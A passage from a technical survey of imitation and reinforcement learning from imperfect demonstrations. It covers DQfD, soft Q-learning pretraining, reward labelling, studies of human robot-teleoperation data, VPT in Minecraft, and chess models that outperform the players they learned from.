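For DQfD, Hester and colleagues recorded "the agent's state, actions, rewards, and terminations" while a person played, and their TD loss uses these rewards during pretraining. Gao and colleagues correctly describe DQfD as a method that uses rewards in the demonstrations, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an overview of the field, states that its demonstrations have no reward signal.

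DQfD's results are therefore not evidence about reward-free demonstrations. The margin loss needs no rewards, but only the TD loss links the values of consecutive states. Hester and colleagues cite earlier work by Bilal Piot and colleagues in which a TD term improved imitation even without rewards. In the game Private Eye, removing the TD loss from pretraining reduced performance at first, but the difference disappeared with further training. Without the margin loss, the network never recovered from its bad initial values. Replacing the margin loss with cross-entropy also gave worse results.

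### What DQfD gained and lost

One person played each of 42 Atari games between three and twelve times, which gave 5,574 to 75,472 recorded steps per game. DQfD started better than DQN without demonstrations in 40 games and averaged a higher score over all of training in 27. It outperformed pure imitation in 31 games and the best demonstration in six.

A later version of the paper added rewards summed over several steps and more frequent replay of surprising experience. These are some of its scores, each averaged over four runs and taken from the best stretch of training.

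| Game | Best demonstration | DQfD | DQN without demonstrations | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 99,320 | 105,929 | 22,290 | 5,903 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 4,638 | 0.1 | 576 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 42,457 | 154 | 43,048 |
| Pong | 0 | 10.7 | 16.7 | −20.4 |
| Video Pinball | 32,420 | 19,123 | 101,340 | 10,656 |

The demonstrations helped most in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a learner without them almost never finds a reward. Even poor demonstrations could help. The person who played Pong did not win any games, but in the first version of the experiments DQfD still outperformed DQN for the first 58 million frames.

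Demonstrations may also have hindered learning. In Road Runner, DQN found a way of scoring that people do not use, and DQfD never matched DQN's final score. In Freeway, DQfD learned faster when demonstrations made up a smaller share of its training data.

### Soft Q-learning and its implicit policy

In *Pretrain Soft Q-Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues aim to pretrain Q from demonstrations that have no reward labels and may include wrong actions. They adapt Zhang and Ma's actor-critic method, which requires only that the demonstrator currently earns at least as much reward as the learner.

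Soft Q-learning adds a bonus for acting randomly, equal to a constant $\epsilon$ times the entropy of the policy. The best policy for given Q-values is then no longer to take the highest-valued action every time. It is the softmax

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\epsilon}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\epsilon}}, \qquad V(s) = \epsilon \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\epsilon}.$$

The experiments use $\epsilon = 0.1$. If the tunnel's value is 0.1 above the courtyard's, the cart takes the tunnel on 73% of trips. Taking logarithms gives

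$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s) = \epsilon \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

so an action's advantage, defined with the soft value $V$, is just its log-probability multiplied by $\epsilon$. A value-based method therefore has an implicit policy, and a loss designed for an actor and a critic can be applied to a single Q-network.

### The constraint on the average

Zhang, Li and colleagues translate the assumption about the demonstrator into $C \ge 0$, where

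$$C = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_D}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \epsilon\,H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

and $H$ is the entropy. The loss for Q is $[-C]_+$, which is zero when the constraint holds. Substituting $\epsilon\log\pi$ for the advantage shows what this requires. Over an episode, the learner's policy must give the demonstrator's actions at least as high a total log-probability, on average, as it gives its own.

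At a single fork, the formula becomes

$$C = (p_D - p)\,(Q_T - Q_C),$$

where $p_D$ and $p$ are the porter's and the learner's probabilities of taking the tunnel. Suppose the porter takes it on 80% of trips, and the initial values are 0.5 for the tunnel and 0.6 for the courtyard. Then $p$ is 0.27 and $C$ is −0.053, so the update raises the tunnel's value and lowers the courtyard's. It stops as soon as the tunnel is ahead. Cloning would continue until the difference reached $0.1\ln 4 = 0.139$, at which point the cart would also take the tunnel 80% of the time.

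With rewards scaled as before, practice eventually widens the difference to 0.6, and the cart takes the tunnel on 99.8% of trips. $C$ is then −0.12, and the update would pull the cart back towards the porter's habits. The learner now performs better than the demonstrator, so the assumption behind the constraint no longer holds. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore stop using the demonstrations early, as Zhang and Ma do.

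### Separate updates and the link to cloning

As in the actor-critic method, the learner makes two updates from the demonstrations, one to Q with the policy held fixed and one to the policy with Q held fixed. Both updates change the same network because the policy is a function of Q.

Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that without this separation the method would reduce to behaviour cloning. The reason is the softmax link, since

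$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_D}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \epsilon\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_D}\Big[\sum_t \log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

and the right-hand side is the cloning gradient. They object to cloning here because Q-values that reproduce the demonstrator's choices need not be accurate estimates of return. In the example, cloning sets the difference to 0.139 because of how often the porter takes the courtyard, while the true difference is 0.6.

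The printed equation sets the cloning gradient equal to $-\nabla\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learner's own expected return including the entropy bonus. Because of the minus sign, a step that increases $\eta$ would make the recorded actions less likely, which is the opposite of cloning. Reducing the loss for Q does make them more likely, so the claimed equivalence with cloning holds for Q's loss but not for the policy's.

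A further calculation shows that separation does not change the direction of the Q update. With the policy held fixed, the gradient for one recorded step is

$$\nabla Q(s_t,a_t) - \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\,\nabla Q(s_t,a).$$

The second term is $\nabla V(s_t)$, so the whole expression is again $\epsilon\nabla\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$. The Q update is therefore behaviour cloning applied only when $C < 0$. The separation matters because the other update, as in the actor-critic method, favours actions whose Q-values are already above average, whether or not the demonstrator took them.

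### One bad action in ten

Because the switch depends on an average, it can tolerate some of the demonstrator's mistakes. Suppose a trip has ten junctions with two routes each, and the learner correctly values the better route 0.2 above the other. The porter chooses correctly at nine junctions and wrongly at one. If the learner and the porter pass the same junctions, each correct choice adds 0.024 to $C$ and the mistake subtracts 0.176. The total is about +0.04, so the demonstrations do not change the Q-values.

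DQfD applies its margin loss at every junction. The loss is 0.6 where the porter demonstrated the right route and 1.0 where the porter demonstrated the wrong one. In the second case, the loss keeps changing the two routes' values until the wrong route's value is 0.8 above the right one's.

Two mistakes in ten exceed the tolerance, because $C$ falls to −0.16 and the switch turns on for all ten recorded actions, including the mistakes. In practice, the learner trains on batches of 32 steps, so a batch with unusually many mistakes could presumably turn the switch on too.

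### Results on four Atari games

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested the method on Space Invaders, Pong, Demon Attack and Ms Pacman. An agent trained with PPO supplied about 40,000 steps of states and actions per game. Each learner trained for 5 million steps, and the first 200,000 to 1 million, depending on the game, were pretraining. The learner also trained with rewards during pretraining.

DQfD learned fastest during pretraining, but the new method improved more afterwards. With cloning, performance dropped sharply when pretraining ended, and the learner almost had to start again. The new method had a smoother transition and exceeded the demonstrator's level in the three games where the paper marks that level.

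The paper presents its evidence as learning curves, without a table of scores or the number of runs per curve, so a reader cannot tell how large or reliable the differences are. No experiment tests the switch and the policy update separately, although either could explain the smoother transition.

The comparison with DQfD also needs care, because DQfD was tested without part of its design. Every method received the same demonstrations, which had no rewards, so DQfD could not have used its TD loss on them in the normal way.

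### What reward labels add

Gao and colleagues also build on soft Q-learning, but their demonstrations include rewards. Their method, Normalized Actor-Critic (NAC), uses the same update for demonstrations and practice. Its main part moves the Q-network in the direction

$$\big(\hat Q - Q(s,a)\big)\,\big(\nabla Q(s,a) - \nabla V(s)\big), \qquad \hat Q = r + \gamma V(s').$$

The second bracket is again the cloning gradient, up to the constant $\epsilon$. The first compares the recorded outcome with the current estimate. The learner copies the action if the outcome was better than expected and moves away from it if the outcome was worse.

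Suppose both routes currently have a value of 0.7. A recorded tunnel trip with a reward of 1 gives a factor of +0.3, and a courtyard trip with a reward of 0.4 gives −0.3, so both recordings favour the tunnel. Without rewards, the courtyard trip could only have favoured the courtyard.

Gao and colleagues had a trained agent drive in the racing game Torcs and replaced 30%, 50% or 80% of its actions with the ones it rated worst. NAC outperformed DQfD and behaviour cloning at every level of corruption, and behaviour cloning's performance fell the most. They also recorded three non-expert players for three hours each. With these recordings, DQfD performed better than NAC at first, but NAC soon overtook it.

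Demonstration labels cover only the recorded routes. In a small grid world, the demonstrations showed only the longer of two paths to a goal, and both NAC and DQfD learned that path. With practice, NAC found the shorter one, while DQfD stayed on the longer one because its margin loss continued to favour the demonstrated actions.

### Filling in missing rewards

*SQIL* (2019) makes up the missing rewards and then uses ordinary Q-learning for pure imitation. Every demonstrated step gets a reward of 1 and every step of the learner's own practice gets 0, so no network has to learn a reward. It outperformed cloning and GAIL in its tests. But a courtyard trip gets the same reward as a tunnel trip, so the Q-values measure how closely behaviour matches the porter's.

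If some of the data has real rewards, the rewards assigned to the rest can be more conservative. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that giving every unlabelled step a reward of zero often works well, even without a reward model. The learner can still use these steps to learn where actions lead, and this benefit can outweigh the error in their rewards.

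Replacing missing rewards with zero can change which route the learner chooses, depending on which steps have labels. Suppose a log contains ten trips by each route, and all the courtyard trips have their true reward of 40. If five of the tunnel trips have their true reward of 100 and the rest get zero, the tunnel averages 50 and the learner still chooses it. If only three are labelled, the tunnel averages 30 and the learner chooses the courtyard. Yu and colleagues reduce this bias by reweighting the data.

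A less drastic method estimates the missing rewards from the labelled ones and subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, which gives a lower bound on the reward. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning*, apply a lower bound only to the reward, which is simpler than finding one for the Q-function or the environment's dynamics. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) considers which steps are most worth labelling. In its analysis, part of the error depends only on which states and actions the data covers, so extra labels cannot reduce it.

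These cautious methods all need some real rewards, because an all-zero reward favours no policy and a reward estimate needs labelled steps.

### Demonstrations without actions

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent using recordings that contain only states. They extend the work of Bob Price and Craig Boutilier, who called this implicit imitation and studied it in small mazes. The agent has to infer the demonstrator's actions, but it receives real rewards for its own practice.

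DIIQN infers the demonstrator's actions by comparing each step the learner takes with the recorded changes of state. For example, if the cart turns left and ends up where the porter did, DIIQN infers that the porter's action was also "left". For each practice step, it also looks for a recording that starts in a similar state, then trains Q on a weighted mixture of the learner's step and the demonstrator's.

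The weight on the demonstrator's step rises when the inferred action has a higher Q-value than the learner's own. It is lower if Q has had little training near that state or if the inferred action is unreliable. In Space Invaders, the weight rose for about 1.5 million steps, stayed level for another million, and fell almost to zero by the end of training at 5 million steps. The learner largely stopped relying on the demonstrator as it improved, without a preset end to pretraining.

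The demonstrator's step comes without a reward, so DIIQN's formula uses the reward the learner received for its own step. If the cart arrives through the courtyard and earns 40 points, the update can credit those points to the porter's tunnel. This does no harm when both steps earn nothing, as many do in games with rare rewards, but it can mislead the learner when the two steps earn different rewards.

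Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis tested DIIQN on five simplified Atari games, using recordings from partly trained DQN agents. Over ten runs, it scored 24% to 130% more than DQN in four games and about the same in Freeway. In Space Invaders, where the demonstrators scored 95, it scored 115 with 15,000 recorded steps, 170 with 30,000 and 186 with 100,000. It also beat three imitation methods that learn from states alone, but those methods did not use the game's rewards.

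### Whether to pretrain Q at all

Two studies from 2026 found little benefit from pretraining Q-values, even when the demonstrations included rewards, which is when pretraining should help most. Both used robot-control methods that use Q-values to improve the actions of a separate cloned policy.

*Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained and randomly initialised Q-networks, starting from the same cloned policy. On six simulated manipulation tasks, pretraining the Q-network gave little or no improvement and sometimes slowed learning. Early advantages disappeared with further online training.

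They attribute this to a difference between the policy Q describes and the one practice will produce. Suppose that at an earlier junction the cart can either take a main corridor worth 80 points or continue to the fork. The cloned cart earns 65 at the fork, so its correct Q-values favour the corridor. Once it has learned to take the tunnel every time, the fork is worth 100 and the preference should reverse. Q-values can therefore be accurate for the clone and still mislead a learner that is about to improve. They tried three ways of improving the policy on the recorded data before practice, but none removed the problem.

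Dong and colleagues trained several policies on the same data and let each one practise. The policies' combined trips, with rewards, gave Q a wider range of actions to compare. Performance after fine-tuning was on average 26% higher than with ordinary Q pretraining. This resembles the finding from policy-based methods that a critic benefits from the clone's own trips.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, drop Q pretraining. They clone the policy, then train a new Q-network on the reward-labelled dataset for only 0.5% of the total training steps before practice begins. They argue that longer training on data full of failures makes Q too pessimistic. On a difficult puzzle task, one algorithm reached a success rate of about 70% with the new network and less than 40% with a pretrained one. On three tasks with human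 demonstrations, most results were about the same with either network.

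## Studies of demonstrations recorded from people

Findings from demonstrations by partly trained or noisy programs may not hold for people, who remember what they have just done, choose different ways of doing the same task, and often succeed in ways that a robot cannot reproduce. Apart from tests on games, such as T-REX's use of demonstrations from novice Atari players, most of the evidence comes from people controlling robot arms.

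### Operators of different skill

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, compared six learning algorithms on five simulated and three real tasks. They released their recordings as Robomimic, and some of the human demonstrations used for posterior behavioural cloning later came from it. For four of the simulated tasks, six people each recorded 50 demonstrations by controlling the robot remotely. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and the less experienced operators took longer to finish.

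The table gives success rates in percent for policies trained on 100 demonstrations from each pair of operators. In Can, the arm moves a drink can into a bin, and in Square it fits a square nut onto a rod. "Cloning with memory" uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. BCQ and CQL are offline reinforcement learning algorithms, and their training also used a reward for completing the task.

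| Task and operators | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, inexperienced | 56.7 | 92.0 | 29.3 | 4.0 |
| Can, adequate | 72.0 | 95.3 | 58.0 | 22.0 |
| Can, experienced | 83.3 | 99.3 | 62.0 | 20.7 |
| Square, inexperienced | 22.0 | 39.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Square, adequate | 27.3 | 45.3 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Square, experienced | 58.7 | 66.0 | 32.0 | 0.7 |

With memory, operator skill made almost no difference on Can, but it still mattered on Square. Adding 100 recordings from the inexperienced pair to the 100 from the experienced pair on Square lowered plain cloning's success rate from 58.7% to 46.7%, but raised the rate for cloning with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%. Adding the adequate pair's recordings instead raised it to 74.0%, so the skill of the extra operators made little difference when the learner had memory. Cloning with memory still did better with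 200 recordings from a single proficient operator, reaching 84.0%.

These figures are for the best version of each policy, which the experimenters found by testing every version saved during training in the simulator. Using the version with the lowest validation loss or the last version instead reduced success by between 10% and 100%. On the real robot, where Mandlekar and colleagues used the last version, policies trained on 200 demonstrations from one operator had success rates of 96.7% for lifting a cube, 73.3% for Can and 3.3% for a difficult assembly task.

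### Cloning and offline reinforcement learning

Mandlekar and colleagues also recorded programs at different stages of training, which allows a direct comparison with human data. On the Can task, BCQ scored 75.3% and plain cloning 64.7% when the demonstrators were programs. With demonstrations from the six human operators, plain cloning scored 86.0% and BCQ 62.7%, while cloning with memory reached 100%. A benchmark made only from partly trained programs would therefore have favoured the algorithm that did worse on the human data. The two datasets also differed in size and in their mixture of good and bad attempts, so human behaviour may not fully explain the reversal.

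The reward for completion may not have been more useful because it does little to distinguish a clumsy success from a skilful one. In an easier test, one operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one successful and one in which the can landed outside the bin. Plain cloning, which copied both without using the rewards, succeeded 64.0% of the time. BCQ succeeded 44.7% of the time and CQL 6.0%, although both used rewards that distinguished the failures from the successes. IRIS, which combines memory with value learning, did best at 75.3%.

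Some newer methods use value estimates to label recordings, but rely mainly on a cloned policy to choose actions. In *Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation* (2026), a critic scores short sequences of actions from human demonstrations and the robot's own attempts. The policy then trains on all the data by imitation, with a quality tag as an extra input. However, the method tags every human demonstration as good, so it identifies mistakes only in the robot's attempts.

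### Pauses, memory and long action sequences

On Square, memory added about 5 percentage points with one proficient operator and 25 with the six operators of mixed skill. Memory helps partly because people's actions depend on things the current camera image does not show. Suppose the porter stops at the fork for nine steps to think and moves on the tenth. The image is the same throughout, so a clone given only the current image learns to move with probability 1/10 at each step. On about 4% of trips, it is still at the fork after 30 steps.

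Action chunking, which Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues analysed as a remedy for compounding error, also gets a robot through such pauses, because the robot carries out several actions before it looks again. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that chunking helps mainly by compensating for a policy's short memory. In four simulated tasks, they trained policies that saw only the last two frames. Some policies learned from people, and others learned from programs that chose actions using only information the policy also had.

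The policies that copied people did best when they carried out several actions between observations, whereas those that copied the programs did best with a new observation after every action or nearly every action. Zeng and colleagues then added pauses, hidden plans and repeated alignment movements to the program's behaviour in a furniture assembly task, and longer sequences of actions between observations became useful again.

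Compounding error mattered more when data was scarce. With 100 demonstrations, even the policy that copied the simpler program did best with sequences of four actions. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, the best length changed only slightly. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues had found long sequences helpful on another assembly task, even with a program that did not rely on memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest that long sequences helped there because the dataset was small, or because discarding the program's failures had made its remaining behaviour depend on the past.

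They also tested corrections, using a version of DAgger in which a person decides when the demonstrator should take over. The person watched failed attempts and marked where each went wrong, but a program supplied the corrections, so the experiment did not test human corrections. Three rounds of 40 corrections fixed many basic errors, such as missed insertions. When the program paused and hesitated as people do, its corrections did not stop the robot from repeating alignment movements, and the best sequence length did not noticeably change.

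A longer memory was more effective. The table gives success rates for two real tasks, each of which the robot learned from more than 500 human demonstrations.

| Frames the policy sees | Actions between looks | Dispensing one pill | Sliding paper into a small bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% | 80% |
| 8 | 2 | 90% | 85% |
| 8 | 8 | 60% | 55% |

Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so the pill policy's improvement from 75% to 90% is a difference of three successes. The reversal in the best sequence length is more convincing because it occurred in both tasks. With 12 frames, the best success rate fell to 75% in both tasks, which suggests that a longer memory also needs more data.

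### How the operator controls the robot

The same person can produce better or worse training data depending on the controls. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025), one person practised equally with three ways of controlling a robot arm: guiding it by hand, moving a virtual-reality (VR) controller, and using a spacemouse, which works like a joystick. The person then recorded 100 demonstrations with each method for each of three tasks.

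Guiding the robot by hand produced the best policies for opening a drawer and turning a glass upside down, but worked less well for pressing the pump on a bottle of hand sanitiser. After a hand-guided demonstration, the robot has to replay the movement to find the commands that would produce it. When the pump pushes back, the recorded positions do not show how hard the person pressed. Li and colleagues corrected for this in a second replay, which completed the task but made the commands jerky. In tasks without strong contact forces, hand guidance gave more consistent actions in similar states, while remote control covered a wider range of states.

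Training on VR demonstrations mixed with some hand-guided ones outperformed training on a single type by an average of 20%. On the glass task, 100 mixed demonstrations gave a success rate of 75%, compared with 70% for 100 hand-guided ones, a difference of one trial in 20. The mixture may still be useful because it requires less hand guidance, which is tiring. In a separate study with 12 people, Li and colleagues found that participants needed less practice with hand guidance, but most would choose remote control to collect data on a large scale.

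Operators may also use information that the robot's cameras do not record. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) trained a robot to pick up a block with the nearer hand when the block started outside its view. When operators could see the block directly during demonstrations, the trained policy chose the correct hand in only 50% of 30 trials, no better than guessing. When operators first made the robot lean over and look, the policy chose correctly every time, and its success rate at moving the block rose from 33% to 60%. Showing operators only the robot's view was not enough if they already knew where the block was and did not look for it, as the policy then chose correctly in 53% of trials.

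To measure how much wasted movement a policy reproduces, the team also trained four copies of π0.5, a large pretrained robot model, on 100 demonstrations each. The share of demonstrations with pauses and detours ranged from 0 to 80%. Between the cleanest and least clean sets, the average path of the wrist grew by 21.5 cm in the demonstrations and 19.4 cm in the policy's own attempts. The policy therefore kept about 90% of the added distance, but only about 45% of the added jerkiness. Training smoothed out much of the roughness but reproduced the detours, which resembles the difference between random slips and systematic errors. The robot also took 29% longer to finish, which success rate does not measure.

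### Successful demonstrations that are hard to copy

Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, start with demonstrations that all succeed and look for those a robot cannot copy reliably. For example, a person can pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, but it may slip from a robot's gripper. Their method, Demo-SCORE, has four steps:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
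2. Let several saved versions of the policy attempt the task, and label each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. Train a small classifier to predict from the robot's state whether an attempt will succeed, and check it on attempts by a different version of the policy.
4. Discard the demonstrations that look most like failed attempts, then train again on the rest.

Demo-SCORE was tested on a simulated task with a square peg, using demonstrations from a skilled person and from programs with different grasping strategies. With 400 labelled attempts, it raised the average success rate from 79.9% to 94.4%. Adding the successful attempts to the original demonstrations, which needs the same labels, gave 88.2%. With fewer than 100 attempts, Demo-SCORE reached 92.0%.

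The tests on a real robot used only human demonstrations, 40 to 120 for each of four tasks. Filtering raised the success rate by 15 to 40 percentage points, and by almost 30 on average. The method tended to discard demonstrations that approached a strawberry from above or gripped a pen by the edge of its cap. On a fifth task, filling a cup with jellybeans, the original policy never finished, so Chen and colleagues scored it on five subtasks. After filtering, the policy completed the whole task in 20% of trials.

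Demo-SCORE needs success labels, which are a simple form of reward, so it does not learn from reward-free data alone. It also needs a first policy that sometimes succeeds, and it cannot identify a good strategy if this policy fails to reproduce it. Chen and colleagues recommend it for the final stage of training, because discarding demonstrations during pretraining could remove useful coverage.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) found that Demo-SCORE discarded some high-quality demonstrations in one task and kept poorer ones. The paper's method, Cupid, selects demonstrations by their estimated contribution to the policy's performance. Adding a measure of demonstration quality helped when operators varied in skill, but hurt in a box-tucking task where the policy learned a brittle strategy from the higher-quality demonstrations.

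### Quality labels in large robot models

Large robot models, often called vision-language-action models, take camera images and a written instruction and produce actions. *π0.7* (2026) trains such a model on good demonstrations, poor ones and failures. Each recording is labelled with its duration, and people add a quality score from 1 to 5 and mark the segments that contain mistakes. When the robot is in use, an operator can ask for fast, high-quality behaviour without mistakes.

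Yan, Gong and colleagues tested whether quality labels improve on plain cloning (*What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, 2026). They pretrained three models on 5,000 imperfect human demonstrations in a simulator, then fine-tuned them on 354 demonstrations of 24 target tasks. They compared giving better demonstrations more weight, keeping only the better half, and adding a quality tag to the instruction. The table gives results for tags that score a whole demonstration on progress in approaching and then manipulating the object.

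| Model | Plain cloning | With quality tags | Average relative change over three training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.4% | 58.0% | +3.9% |
| SmolVLA | 5.1% | 8.8% | +23.4% |
| X-VLA | 25.8% | 27.8% | +5.6% |

The first two columns come from a single run. Across all nine runs, tags helped in six, made no difference in one and hurt in two. For π0.5 and SmolVLA, the variation between runs was larger than the average gain, and for X-VLA it was about as large. The best way to use the labels also differed between models, and X-VLA did better when it trained only on the better half.

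Pretraining made a much larger difference than the quality tags. On ten real tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 9.6% of trials after fine-tuning alone and 31.7% when it had first cloned 19,250 simulated human demonstrations. Adding quality tags raised this to 32.5%, two more successes in 240 trials. Imperfect human demonstrations can therefore be useful for pretraining even when nobody has sorted them, at least if the model is then fine-tuned on a small set of demonstrations for the target task.

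The labels in this study also require information that ordinary recordings lack. Yan and colleagues calculated progress from the simulator's record of object positions and contacts, so the labels resemble a reward. The scores correlated with human judgements at 0.53 or 0.61, depending on the formula. They may undervalue preparation and recovery, which bring little immediate progress.

### Skill, strategy and coverage vary together

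None of these studies varies operator skill alone. Mandlekar and colleagues had two people at each skill level, who could differ in speed, in how they gripped objects and in which states they visited. Any of these could have contributed to the 37-point difference on Square between plain cloning from experienced operators' recordings and from inexperienced operators' recordings. Adding a second pair's recordings also doubled the data, so the learner with memory may have benefited from quantity or coverage.

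Li and colleagues held the person constant, but the controls affected the consistency of actions, the range of states and the accuracy of the recorded commands. Filtering also changes several things at once, because it alters the mixture of strategies and reduces the amount of data. Yan and colleagues controlled for the amount of data by comparing the better half of their demonstrations, ranked by the same progress measure as the tags in the table, with a random half of equal size. The better half gave success rates 1.1 to 5.8 points higher on the two models they tested. This suggests that the labels contained useful information, but it does not show whether they selected for skill or for an easier strategy.

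In a cleaner experiment, operators of different skill would follow the same strategy from the same starting positions and record equal numbers of demonstrations. These conditions are easier to control when programs produce the demonstrations, as in the comparison by Zeng and colleagues, but researchers must then decide in advance which human habits the programs should have.

### Learning Minecraft from unlabelled videos

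Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, used about 70,000 hours of online videos of people playing Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. The videos do not show which keys the players pressed, so the researchers paid people to play while software recorded their actions. They trained a network on 1,962 hours of this play to infer each action from the frames before and after it. The network identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of recorded play would have been almost as useful.

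They then trained a policy on the videos by behaviour cloning, using the inferred actions as labels. They had removed videos with visual overlays or the wrong game mode, but had not filtered for skill. The clone learned to chop trees, hunt and swim, but made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players.

The next stage was reinforcement learning, which rewarded the policy for each item on the way to making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. A randomly initialised policy received almost no reward, since collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row. A policy that started from the clone got as far as making furnaces but never smelted iron. The best results came from training the clone further on videos of the early game before reinforcement learning.

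| Item obtained within ten minutes | Best learner | People given the same goal |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The learner also had to stay close to the clone during practice. Without a penalty for moving away from it, progress stopped at crafting tables and other early items. Baker and colleagues think that reinforcement learning erased the clone's later skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe, because the learner was still practising earlier ones and the later skills did not yet earn rewards.

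Further training on recordings of paid players building houses increased the number of crafting tables the clone made 213-fold, compared with 2.5-fold for the early-game videos. Yet in preliminary experiments, reinforcement learning again worked better when it started from the weaker clone, the early-game version. Baker and colleagues did not compare videos by the skill of the players, so their results don't show how much recordings of better players would have helped.

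## Evidence from chess and language models

A language model learns to write by behaviour cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstrators are the people who wrote the training text, which includes typos and mistakes. Pretraining minimises the same log-likelihood loss used to train the cloned cart. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues with a smaller set of prompts and written answers, which, like the pretraining text, come without scores. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) explains that SFT is also behaviour cloning.

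Trying out actions is easier in language than in robotics because choosing a token only adds it to the text. A language model can therefore generate whole episodes without a hospital or a simulator. This removes the main practical obstacle to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), although the reward is still missing.

### A vote among players

Chess is a convenient test of cloning from many imperfect demonstrators, because ratings measure each player's skill. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, ask when a clone can outperform every player it learned from. Suppose $k$ players contribute equally to the data and face the same positions. A perfect clone learns their average policy,

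$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac1k \sum_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i(a \mid s).$$

Its expected reward for a move is the average of the players' rewards, which cannot exceed the best player's.

The clone can do better if it samples at a low temperature $\tau$, which changes the probabilities to

$$\pi_\tau(a \mid s) = \frac{\bar\pi(a \mid s)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} \bar\pi(a' \mid s)^{1/\tau}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the policy unchanged. Near zero, the clone always plays the most probable move, which amounts to a vote among the players. (The paper's printed formula exponentiates the probabilities instead of their logarithms, but it has the same limit at zero.)

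Suppose three players each choose the right move in some position 60% of the time, and otherwise each plays a wrong move that the other two never play. The right move then makes up 60% of the data and each wrong move 13.3%. The clone plays the right move 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 87% of the time at 0.5, and almost always at temperatures near zero.

The vote can succeed even when each player is usually wrong. If each player finds the right move 40% of the time and plays each of three wrong moves 20% of the time, the right move is still the most common and wins the vote. But if all the players' mistakes are the same wrong move, that move makes up 60% of the data, and lowering the temperature makes the error more frequent, until the clone plays it every time.

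The vote is also weaker if each player always makes the same move in a given position. Suppose each of three players knows the right move in 60% of positions, independently of the others. At least two are right in 64.8% of positions. In another 28.8%, only one is right and the three moves tie, so a random choice among them is right a third of the time, which adds 9.6 percentage points. The clone is therefore right in 74.4% of positions, and more players would raise this figure as long as their mistakes kept differing.

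### The ratings

Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of games from Lichess, an online chess server. They made three datasets, from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The training data included each game's moves and result, but not the board positions, the rules or the players' ratings. They rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

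At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although the paper also gives about 1450 for the first. These models outperformed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform its players at any temperature.

For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points per position on average, but by much more in a few positions. One would expect this if players blunder at critical moments and in different ways.

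The vote is partly a metaphor. Most positions after the opening occur only once in the data, so the network has to infer from similar positions what other players would have done.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in this way. In positions common enough to compare, moves varied less in the datasets that included stronger players. But the three datasets differ in skill as well as diversity. The experiment also does not rule out the possibility that a small network that is not given the board position cannot play much above 1500, whatever its data.

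### Shared misconceptions and specialists

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea with invented facts so that they could control what each demonstrator knew. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on sentences that simulated demonstrators wrote about fictional people and places. When 100 demonstrators each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0 and about 20% at temperature 1.

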